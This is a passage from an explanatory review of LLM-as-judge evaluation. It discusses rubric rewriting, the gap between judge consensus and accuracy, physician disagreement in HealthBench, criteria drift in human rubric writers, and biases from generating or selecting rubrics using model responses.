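The edited version both rewrites the disputed clauses and presents the rubric as a list, so comparing it with the original does not isolate the effect of the rewriting. The list alone had a tau of 0.480, so the rewriting may have recovered a little of the agreement lost with the new layout. Han and Kim did not plan a test of the difference between the two list versions, and it is small enough to be noise.

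Han and Kim counted a rise in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The results on the other two datasets did not meet this standard. On USR, a set of chatbot conversations, alpha rose by 0.027 and the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.005. On HealthBench, alpha fell by 0.012 and macro-F1 against doctors' verdicts fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine planned tests.

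The HealthBench result is a weak test of the method. The five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the evaluated items, so, by a rough estimate, agreement on those items would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise the overall figure by 0.05. None of the five came with examples. The editor and three of the judges on the panel were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured readings that those judges already shared.

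### Consensus without accuracy

An edit can make judges agree with one another without bringing them closer to people. Suppose a criterion for the tick question is "gives appropriate follow-up advice". The doctors who scored the answers took this to mean telling the user when to see a doctor. Three of the five judges think it means listing symptoms, and two read it as the doctors did. The tested model lists symptoms but doesn't mention seeing a doctor:

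| Criterion | Judges' verdicts | Doctors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Gives appropriate follow-up advice" | 3 met, 2 unmet | Unmet |
| "Lists symptoms to watch for in the following weeks" | 5 met | Unmet |

The new wording is clearer, and the judges now agree completely, but two of them have switched from the right answer to the wrong one. An editor who sees only the judges' disagreement can tell that the criterion has two readings, but not which one the doctors intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

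Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. In preliminary checks, Han and Kim gave the judges a response that consisted entirely of requests for more information, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response should fail, but then used "met" to mean that the response had the fault.

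Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how far consensus and accuracy can diverge. Five judges and three people each rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
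| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between people. An evaluator who saw only the first two columns might miss this gap and conclude that the judges could replace people.

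Task quality had the smallest gap, at 88%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to its checkable requirements, such as following the task's constraints. This is plausible, but task quality was the only such criterion in the study.

Averaging several judges improves their agreement with people, but only up to a point. For linguistic acceptability, the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report imply a correlation with the average of two people of about 0.25 for a single judge and 0.38 for the average of five. Because the judges share some errors, the researchers estimate that even an unlimited panel of similar judges would reach only about 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 for a third person. But on task quality, the average of two judges was already slightly closer to the people than a third person was.

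### When the human raters disagree

People often disagree with each other on the scores that these comparisons treat as the standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether responses met HealthBench criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 94% of cases had only two doctors. Because about 77% of verdicts were "met", doctors would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only about 0.36.

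Disagreement between doctors limits how often any judge can agree with them, because a judge can match only one of two opposite verdicts. If every case had two doctors and they agreed 77.5% of the time, even an ideal judge would match at most about 89% of individual verdicts (77.5% plus half of the remaining 22.5%).

HealthBench found that its GPT-4.1 judge agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the judge's macro-F1 of 0.709 mainly reflects the doctors' disagreement. But the judges may still be making mistakes. Han and Kim removed tied cases from their HealthBench comparison, and their panel's macro-F1 was still only 0.681 with the original criteria. Split votes can't explain that score, although some of the doctors' remaining verdicts may be wrong because two doctors can make the same mistake.

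Clearer criteria might reduce the doctors' disagreement, but the evidence is limited. Differences between the 34 criteria explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. This doesn't rule out a large benefit from rewording, because the figure doesn't capture problems that all the criteria share. If all 34 were equally vague, the choice of criterion would explain none of the variation, but clearer wording could still reduce disagreement on every one.

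Missing information in the conversation had a clearer association with disagreement. A separate group of doctors had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Doctors may agree on how to respond when medicine has no settled answer, for example by explaining the options. But if a user asks about a dose without giving the patient's age, one doctor may assume an adult and another a child. An evaluator can prevent this by adding the age to the question or telling raters what to assume. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain after such changes.

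In the instruction-following test by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o's tau with the average human score was 0.79 for responses on which all three people agreed, 0.56 where two agreed, and 0.22 where all three gave different scores. The last figure is low partly because the average of three conflicting scores is an unreliable target and may not represent anyone's opinion. Responses that everyone scores alike are also likely to be clearly good or clearly bad, which makes them easier for a judge to rank.

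How researchers combine human scores can affect whether a judge appears better than a person. For task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.418 between a judge and one person, below the 0.474 between two people. When they compared the judges with the average of all three people, the correlation rose to 0.519. The judges then seemed to beat the human raters, but only because an average is less noisy than one person's scores. To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person's scores aside and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

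The choice of human raters also matters. Dev and colleagues asked three administrative assistants to grade student essays after a short training module. The assistants' average error against expert scores was 0.159, compared with 0.134 for GPT-4.1. A judge that agreed perfectly with the assistants would therefore have been less accurate than GPT-4.1 against the expert scores.

Experts' scores may also reflect habits that an evaluator doesn't want a judge to copy. In the essays that Kucia and colleagues used for overall scoring, human scores correlated with essay length at 0.71, while Llama 3.1 70B's scores correlated with it at 0.47. The longer essays may have been better, since students with more to say tend to write more. But if the human raters were rewarding length itself, an edit that made the judge do the same would increase agreement and make the scores worse.

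## Why people change their criteria after seeing responses

The experiments on agreement all started with an existing rubric. In practice, people often write or revise criteria while reading responses, so the responses can influence the criteria used to grade them.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this change "criteria drift". They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen works in four steps:

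1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that the developer wants to test and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Some are computer code and others are instructions for an LLM judge.
3. While GPT-4 works, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the developer's marks.

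Shankar and colleagues asked nine practitioners experienced in building LLM software to try the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. All nine worked on the same task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they rejected outputs with any entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. An output listing "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "running shoes" would fail the original criterion but pass the relaxed one.

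Other changes came from ambiguity in the task. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags, and one participant noticed that some outputs included "#Nike" while others gave only "Nike". Two other participants differed on whether "Nike" was acceptable. One didn't want the model to take any entity from a hashtag, and the other objected only to the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched the grades of only one of them.

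Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing criteria, but one of them was still among the five whose criteria changed later. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. Someone who revises a criterion partway through therefore needs to regrade the earlier outputs, or the final scores will mix two standards.

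Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and they compare this to how courts keep developing standards as new cases arrive. But the 40-minute sessions were too short to show whether criteria eventually settle. The sample was small, nearly everyone worked on the same task, and participants were recruited through a call for people interested in this problem. The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, even on a task that looks simple, but not that it is unavoidable.

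Starting with suggested criteria may also have encouraged revisions. All nine participants used criteria suggested by GPT-4, so some may have been working out what they thought of criteria they hadn't written. People who start with their own carefully written criteria might change them less.

A separate test of EvalGen shows why the benefit of human criteria is hard to measure. On 100 product descriptions, four checks based on the researchers' criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from an older system that devised its own criteria caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On 84 medical summaries, both systems caught 33% of the bad outputs. Two of the researchers had graded all the product descriptions and summaries, apparently before the team chose its criteria, so the advantage on product descriptions could come from better human judgment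 in general or from criteria that suited those 100 outputs.

### Criteria written before and after reading

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages more clearly. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each participant received three prompts, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and spent about ten minutes per prompt writing criteria before seeing any responses. Participants then read responses by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones.

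The dietitians' attention shifted noticeably between the stages. The table shows the average number of criteria on some of the subjects they covered:

| Subject of the criteria | Written before reading | Added or revised after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response is easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
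| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The first two rows show that none of the dietitians wrote a criterion about clarity or formatting until they saw responses. The lower figures in the last column for follow-up questions and personalisation do not mean that the dietitians abandoned these concerns, because that column doesn't count criteria that stayed the same.

Some of the new criteria addressed faults in responses. A dietitian added a criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling after a response to a weight-loss prompt recommended both. Other criteria described something a response had done well. After one response began by saying that a food product was a poor choice for the user and explaining why, a dietitian required responses to state "right away" whether a product was ideal. Another criterion was for responses to include a bulleted list of foods.

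Adding a criterion based on a fault lowers the score of the model that made the mistake, while adding one based on an attractive feature raises the score of the model whose response had it.

Szymanski and colleagues also asked five LLMs to write criteria in the same two stages. Unlike people, the LLMs rarely responded to missing or incorrect content, and mostly turned what the responses contained into requirements. For example, before reading any responses, a dietitian required cereal recommendations to state the sugar content. Claude 3.5 Haiku added a similar criterion only after a response mentioned it. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and received minimal instructions, so newer models might be more critical.

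LLMs and experts sometimes added conflicting criteria after reading the same responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a criterion requiring responses to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian added that responses shouldn't mention the term at all.

The researchers ask whether the changes were genuine drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and then does poorly on new data. They can't tell from this study, because they didn't apply the criteria to new responses. They also had no comparison group that spent another 15 minutes on the criteria without reading any responses, so a dietitian might have thought of clarity and formatting just from having more time and being asked again for ideas.

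They recommend that experts write criteria from the prompt first and, if resources allow, return later to inspect responses for errors and omissions. They point out that educators advise writing a rubric before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues cite education to make the opposite point, noting that instructors often update their rubrics as they discover common mistakes. The two practices are compatible if the instructor keeps the original rubric and can say what prompted each change.

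Some teams show their experts an LLM judge's ratings as well as the responses. In one project, described in the observational study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), developers did this when they asked experts whether the draft criteria captured meaningful qualities. The experts disagreed with the judge in some cases, so they were not simply deferring to it. Still, an earlier score can influence a later one, as Kapetanovic and colleagues found with LLM judges. Experts could avoid this risk by recording their own opinions before they see the judge's ratings.

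More experience with responses doesn't necessarily make people better at judging them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. During the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round, they paid more attention to references, which are important, but tended to trust answers that had many of them without considering whether the sources were authentic or relevant. A chatbot can easily imitate a well-referenced answer.

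### Changed scores and changed criteria

A person can also change a score without changing any criterion. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated. They rated each idea on eight fixed qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

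The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher on average in the second round, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero. Individual scores were much less stable. The intraclass correlation between a person's two scores was 0.586, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a real change of opinion.

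The importance that participants gave to each quality stayed about the same, so most of the instability was in how they scored the idea. This doesn't contradict the EvalGen study, because the Duke participants couldn't add or redefine qualities. But it suggests that when EvalGen's users changed earlier marks, some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, which would have appeared even if their criteria had been stable.

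Zhang and colleagues also examined what happens when developers tune a system to one set of human scores. Between the rounds, they adjusted an LLM evaluator to match the first-round ratings, then used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. To separate better ideas from more generous raters, they used the repeated idea as a reference:

corrected gain = (change in the average score of the AI ideas) − (change in the score of the repeated idea)

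If the AI ideas' average score rose from 6.0 to 6.5 while the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44, the corrected gain would be only 0.06 points. In the experiment, the apparent improvement disappeared after the correction.

The correction is uncertain because it relies on one repeated idea per person, and the average change in that idea's score was not clearly different from zero. A small real improvement could have gone undetected. The method is still useful for anyone revising a rubric over several weeks, since including a few old responses in each new batch would show whether the graders have become more generous.

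### Evidence from hiring decisions

None of these studies randomly assigned some people to read responses and others not to, so they can't establish that the responses caused the changes. The best-known causal evidence on shifting criteria comes from hiring. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, ran three experiments in which people evaluated job applicants:

| Participants | Job | What the experiment tested |
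|---|---|---|
| 73 | Police chief | Whether a credential seems more important when a man has it |
| 112 | Women's studies professor | Whether the pattern favours women in a job associated with women |
| 117 | Police chief | Whether committing to criteria first prevents discrimination |

In a hiring study, participants judged applicants for police chief who had either street experience or formal education. They changed their idea of what the job required, rating a credential as more important when the favoured candidate, a man, had it. But they didn't see a man as better educated or more streetwise than a woman with the same background. For a women's studies position, the favoured candidate was a woman.

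In the third experiment, some participants committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. They did not discriminate, while those who did not commit favoured the man. The groups differed only in when they set their criteria, which suggests that the freedom to adjust them afterwards was a cause of the discrimination.

Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the evaluators who considered themselves most objective were the most biased. This would make sense if people used the adjusted criteria to convince themselves they had chosen on merit.

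*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), a later replication, casts doubt on part of this. The team, which included Uhlmann, combined materials from the first police-chief experiment and a 2007 follow-up and recruited a much larger sample. This time, male evaluators favoured female candidates. Female evaluators showed some bias against women, but that result depended on how the data were analysed.

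Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the studies, or participants may have guessed the purpose of the study. Tierney and colleagues found some support for both explanations, because people who strongly rejected sexism and people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women. The original experiments were also small, so their results may have been partly due to chance.

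The men's preference was again strongest when the experimenters had made them feel objective, though this time they preferred female candidates. Feeling objective may strengthen whatever preference a person already has, but one reversed replication is weak evidence for that general claim.

The replication did not repeat the commitment experiment, so that result is still based on 117 people. Tierney and colleagues describe a related experiment by Ebersole (2019), which was large and preregistered. Participants read about studies that used different methods to compare home care with day care for children. Some participants had to state which method was more valid before they learned the results, and their prior beliefs did not affect how they later rated the methods. Participants who did not have to commit rejected the method of a study that contradicted their beliefs.

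These experiments are fairly different from grading text. The hiring participants reacted to a person's sex, whereas a rubric writer is more likely to favour their employer's model or a fluent style. Hiding the model's name would remove the preference for the employer's model but not the preference for fluent style. We also can't use the size of the hiring effect to estimate the size of any effect on rubrics, especially since the hiring effect reversed direction in the replication.

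A writer's preference for a response may similarly influence how they weight the criteria. In the tick rubric, correct use of tweezers is worth 5 points and a list of symptoms is worth 3. A response that only explains the tweezers scores 5/8, or 62.5%, and one that only lists symptoms scores 3/8, or 37.5%. If a writer likes the second response and decides that symptoms matter more, swapping the two weights also swaps the scores. The judgments about which criteria each response meets remain correct, and the writer could give a respectable medical reason for either set of weights.

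### Discovery and fitting

Reading responses first helps because people can't foresee every way an answer may fail. If the writer of the tick rubric learned about the petroleum jelly mistake only from a response, keeping the rubric unchanged to stay neutral would mean knowingly ignoring the mistake. Responses can also show that an instruction is ambiguous, as the hashtags did, or that a criterion was stricter than its writer intended.

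Committing to criteria in advance has a drawback for the same reason. In the hiring experiment, the applicant's sex was irrelevant to the job, so participants lost nothing by setting their criteria without knowing it. A model's response, however, contains both irrelevant features, such as the model's characteristic style, and relevant ones, such as a dangerous mistake nobody anticipated. Committing to criteria before reading the response keeps both kinds of features from influencing the rubric.

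The case against revising criteria after seeing responses is that the writer has seen only some of the possible ones. The writer adds a criterion for a fault that appears in this sample but may miss an equally serious fault that doesn't. If most of the responses share a weakness, the writer may come to see it as normal and lower the standard. The writer can also turn an attractive feature into a requirement, even though a good answer could do without it. All this can happen without any intention to favour a model, and the writer may experience it as learning.

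A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the writer would defend the new criterion for a response from another source. Three of the changes from the studies above show how this works:

| Change to the criteria | Case from another source | Sign of discovery | Sign of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses should not recommend a paleo diet | A different model recommends one | The writer still objects | The writer accepts it |
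| Responses should state right away whether a product is ideal | A different model gives the same advice but puts its conclusion last | The writer would deduct points | The writer thinks the answer is just as good |
| Most entities, rather than all, should be proper nouns | A different model usually returns only proper nouns but includes one ordinary noun | The writer accepts the output | The writer would reject it |

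The change in the third row is the hardest to judge. The prompt asked for well-known entities that would appear in a source like Wikipedia, and some of those are not proper nouns, so relaxing the criterion may have corrected a mistake. But if the two participants had first seen a model that returned only proper nouns, they might have kept the stricter version. In that case, the model's typical performance would have determined the standard, rather than the task's purpose.

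A writer's own answer to this question is weak evidence, since people who are confident of their objectivity can still be biased. The test is more convincing when the writer grades a real response from another model without knowing which model wrote it. A colleague who hasn't read any of the responses could also judge whether the new criterion follows from the task.

A rubric can still be unfair when a criterion passes this test, because the test applies only to criteria that the writer added and doesn't reveal missing ones. The petroleum jelly criterion passes easily, but the tick rubric still has no penalty for burning the tick off.

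One remedy is to replace the specific fault with the principle behind it. "The response recommends a removal method that could cause harm" covers petroleum jelly, burning, and methods nobody has thought of yet. But the judge now has to know which methods are harmful, so two judges may disagree more often. Listing petroleum jelly and burning as examples can reduce this problem. Another safeguard is to revise the rubric using one set of responses and score the models on a different set, although this doesn't help if the first set came from only one of the models.

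Researchers could measure the influence of responses on rubrics directly with a randomised experiment. One group of writers would read responses by model A and another would read responses by model B, with equal time and the same task. Each group's rubrics would then score new responses by both models:

effect of exposure = (A's lead under rubrics by readers of A) − (A's lead under rubrics by readers of B)

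If A leads by 6 points under the first group's rubrics and trails by 2 under the second group's, the effect is 8 points in favour of the model whose responses the writers had read. A negative effect would mean that reading a model's responses made the rubric harsher on it, which might happen if writers mostly noticed faults. If both groups had discovered only general requirements of the task, the effect would be close to zero. Adding a third group that read no responses would show whether reading improved the rubrics at all, provided independent experts also judged the new responses.

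## Rubrics generated or selected from model responses

Writing rubrics for a single dataset can take hundreds of doctors or bankers, as Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues note in *Rubricon* (2026). Developers therefore often ask a language model to write the criteria, and many give it sample responses to work from. These methods use the responses deliberately, unlike criteria drift, which people don't plan.

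### Contrastive generation

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rubric writer a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and asks for criteria that explain the difference, a method it calls contrastive rubric generation. The writer produces "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements of the prompt, and "principles", which describe less obvious qualities such as sound reasoning. If the preferred answer to the tick question recommends tweezers and the rejected one recommends petroleum jelly, the writer might produce the principle "recommends a removal method that does not irritate the tick".

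The same model then judges the two responses again using the rubric, and a filter keeps the rubric only if the model picks the preferred response. A rubric can pass this filter by rewarding a feature that the preferred response has only by coincidence. If the preferred tick answer happened to use a numbered list, a rubric that rewarded numbered lists would pass, and would later lower the score of a sound answer written in plain prose.

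The preferences don't always come from people either. For science and medical prompts, *OpenRubrics* collected answers from small open-weight models and used two reward models (models trained to score responses) to pick the best and worst. If the reward models scored long answers higher, length could become a rubric criterion.

Liu and colleagues use the surviving rubrics to train a generator that reads only the prompt, so it can't adapt a rubric to a tested model's answers. It may still reproduce patterns from the pairs in its training data.

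*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before writing the rubric. A model assesses each response on whichever qualities are relevant, such as logic or safety, and must quote the passages that support each assessment. A second model call turns the differences between the responses into a short rubric. The aim is to avoid redundant criteria, which seem to be common. When the researchers randomly deleted criteria from an existing training set and retrained their model, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points.

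Unlike the *OpenRubrics* generator, the *CDRRM* generator learns to write criteria with both responses as input. An evaluator who used it this way to compare two models would grade their answers with criteria drawn from those same answers.

### Difficulty filtering

A criterion that every response meets can't separate the tested models, so some methods look for criteria that models fail. The simplest way is to ask an LLM for them. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell GPT-4.1 that, as a rule of thumb, the model should fail about 50% of the items in a rubric. GPT-4.1 writes this first rubric from the prompt alone, so it has to predict which items a model would fail.

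*Rubricon* measures failures instead. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and an LLM judge applies every criterion to five responses by a strong model and three by a weak one. The software then calculates:

edge = (share of strong-model responses that meet the criterion) − (share of weak-model responses that meet it)

A criterion's edge is the share of strong responses that meet it minus the share of weak ones that do. If four of the five strong responses and one of the three weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. *Rubricon* keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge and adds useful criteria from the other four drafts, ignoring any that all eight responses met every time. It later removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, since weak responses meet those more often than strong ones.

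A large edge can reflect a model's habits rather than the quality of its responses. In the main experiments, the strong responses came from GPT-5.1 and the weak ones from the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A formatting habit that GPT-5.1 has and Llama lacks would get a high edge, and the rubric might then favour other OpenAI models. Tkachenko and colleagues later used these rubrics to rank eight models, including two versions of GPT-5.2. They report the average correlation between these rankings and those from expert rubrics, but that can't show whether GPT-5.2 placed too high.

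Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, show that automatically selecting criteria only by the scores they produce can let invalid ones through. They had a model propose revisions to each rubric, then chose among them using six sample responses of varying quality. The selection favoured criteria that gave different responses different scores and on which two judges agreed. Of the criteria chosen, 17.84% were invalid, for example because they didn't match what the task required. When the researchers discarded invalid criteria before selecting, none were chosen, and a little over half of the improvement in discrimination between responses remained.

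### Revision during training

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In GRPO, the method that most of the experiments here use, what the model learns from a response depends on how its score compares with the others:

training signal = (score of the response) − (average score of the group)

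Standard GRPO also divides this by the spread of the scores. If all eight responses in a group score 0.8, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A new criterion that only four of the eight meet would restore the signal. This gives developers a reason to revise the rubric as the model improves. Qian and colleagues cite DR Tulu, a project that trains models to write research reports and keeps updating its rubrics using the trained model's latest responses.

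Revising the rubric makes progress harder to measure, because a lower score may reflect stricter criteria rather than worse responses. To make a fair comparison, the developer has to regrade the earlier responses with the new rubric.

### Rubrics written without responses

Other generators work without responses. In one prompt, Qian and colleagues instruct the model to use only the query and not to "inspect or speculate about candidate responses". The system in *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the query, but it tests each proposed criterion on responses it generates itself, without seeing the benchmark responses that the rubric will grade.

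People can follow the same rule. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria for 1,147 pairs of responses without seeing either response. Two annotators worked independently on each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged their rubrics. The team used responses only at the end, when it spot-checked some rubrics against other model responses to confirm that the criteria still separated good answers from bad. If a criterion changed after this check, it would be informed by responses, but not by the ones it later graded.

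HealthBench, PaperBench (which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research papers) and ResearchRubrics (which tests AI research assistants) also use human-written criteria. A criterion can be called human-written even if a doctor wrote it while reading chatbots' answers. To judge whether a benchmark might favour or penalise particular models, an evaluator needs to know whether the writers saw model responses, which models produced them, and whether anyone later dropped criteria because models met them too easily.

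### The selection effect

Even when every criterion is fair, selecting criteria based on one model's results can make equally good models look unequal. Suppose models A and B each meet 70 of 100 possible criteria, and whether A meets a criterion is independent of whether B does. To make a harder rubric of 20 criteria, an evaluator picks 10 at random from the 70 that A met and 10 from the 30 that A failed. A then meets 10 of the 20 criteria, while B meets 14 on average.

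A's responses now score 50%. On average, B meets 7 of the 10 criteria that A met and 7 of the 10 that A failed, so its expected score is still 70%. B has a 20-point lead only because A failed half of the rubric's criteria, compared with 30% of the full set.

Scoring new responses removes this gap only if A's failures were down to chance. Let ρ be the correlation between A's original verdicts and its verdicts on new responses to the same prompts. On the criteria A met the first time, its chance of meeting them again is 70% + 30% × ρ. On those it failed, the chance is 70% − 70% × ρ. Each group makes up half of the rubric, so:

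A's expected score = 70% − 20% × ρ

A still scores 50% if it always repeats its failures (ρ = 1), but 70% if its earlier failures don't predict the new ones at all (ρ = 0).

Models often share weaknesses, so B may also do worse than usual on criteria that A failed. If r is the correlation between A's original verdicts and B's, the same reasoning gives B an expected score of 70% − 20% × r, and:

B's expected lead = 20 percentage points × (ρ − r)

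| How far A repeats itself (ρ) | How far B resembles A (r) | A's score | B's score | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 54% | 60% | 6 points |

The bias therefore depends on how much more A resembles its earlier version than B does. So filtering against one of the tested models is especially risky, because a model usually resembles itself more than it resembles its competitors.

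Contrastive generation can produce the opposite bias. If the rubric writer turns A's strengths into requirements and ends up with 18 criteria that A met and 2 that it failed, A scores 90% on those responses, while B's expected score is still 70%.

A developer may want a training rubric that concentrates on a model's failures, since those are what the model needs to improve. The same rubric becomes a problem when someone uses it to compare the model with others.

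### Whether responses improve a rubric

The main arguments for using model responses to generate or select rubrics are that the resulting rubrics better distinguish stronger responses from weaker ones and cover more of the mistakes models make. Three sets of experiments compared these rubrics with rubrics based only on the prompt, and whether responses helped depended on how the method used them.

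Qian and colleagues had the small model GLM-4.7-Flash write rubrics with and without responses in view, then use them to choose between pairs of answers. The table shows how often its choice matched the benchmark's preference label:

| Benchmark | No rubric | Prompt-only | Response-informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 59.7% |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
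| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.1% | 64.5% | 59.9% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Prompt-only and response-informed rubrics each scored higher on three of the six benchmarks, with unweighted averages of 67.1% and 67.9%. Judging without a rubric also averaged 67.1%. On four benchmarks, the response-informed result fell between the prompt-only and no-rubric results. This may be because a model that reads the answers first forms an overall preference and writes criteria to match it, so the rubric partly reproduces the judgment the model would have made without one.

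The choice of judge could matter more than whether a rubric is informed by model responses. In another comparison, response-informed rubrics were 14.5 percentage points more accurate than prompt-only ones when Llama 3.1 405B applied them, but 1.1 points less accurate when Qwen3.5-397B did.

In the second comparison, from *Rubricon*, Tkachenko and colleagues ran an existing rubric generator with the prompt alone and again with extra context. The context improved the correlation with expert rubrics on three of four benchmarks. But on two of those three, HealthBench and the professional benchmark PRBench, the context included expert-written answers or reasoning as well as model responses. With only model responses as context, the correlation rose from 0.225 to 0.301 on consumer questions but fell from 0.361 to 0.267 on ProfBench, which had just 28 tasks. On *RubricBench*, accuracy hardly changed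 (52.9% and 52.4%).

*Chasing the Tail* found clearer gains with a more elaborate method. GPT-4.1 starts with a prompt-only rubric and a pool of responses from other models. In each round, it compares the two highest-scoring responses and revises the rubric to capture what distinguishes them. Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model whose own responses were not in the pool:

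| Rubric used in training | Health: win rate | HealthBench score | Finance: win rate | PRBench finance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Revised with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

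The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases. The two benchmark scores also rose, and they are better evidence because they use experts' criteria.

However, the prompt-only rubric was never revised. To separate the benefit of seeing responses from the benefit of revising, GPT-4.1 would need to revise a rubric four times without seeing any responses. The pair of responses from the weaker model provides a partial check. One revision with them did little, so revising once is not enough by itself.

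Yang and colleagues later tested their own version of this method on nine sets of paired answers, without showing it the answers to be graded. Their version chose the preferred answer 76.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% for a rubric written directly from the prompt and 73.3% for the best prompt-only checklist. These results suggest that repeatedly comparing good responses helps, but that just adding responses to the prompt doesn't reliably help.

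Responses can also reveal criteria missing from a rubric. After choosing a draft, *Rubricon* has a model write deliberately weak responses whose flaws the current rubric might miss. A reviewer model that sees only the task and one response lists the response's defects, and another model call turns any the rubric overlooked into criteria. In *Rubricon*, responses were more useful for finding missing criteria than for choosing between drafts. Across four benchmarks, adding the missing criteria raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, while choosing the draft with the highest edge had raised it only from 0.359 to 0.364.

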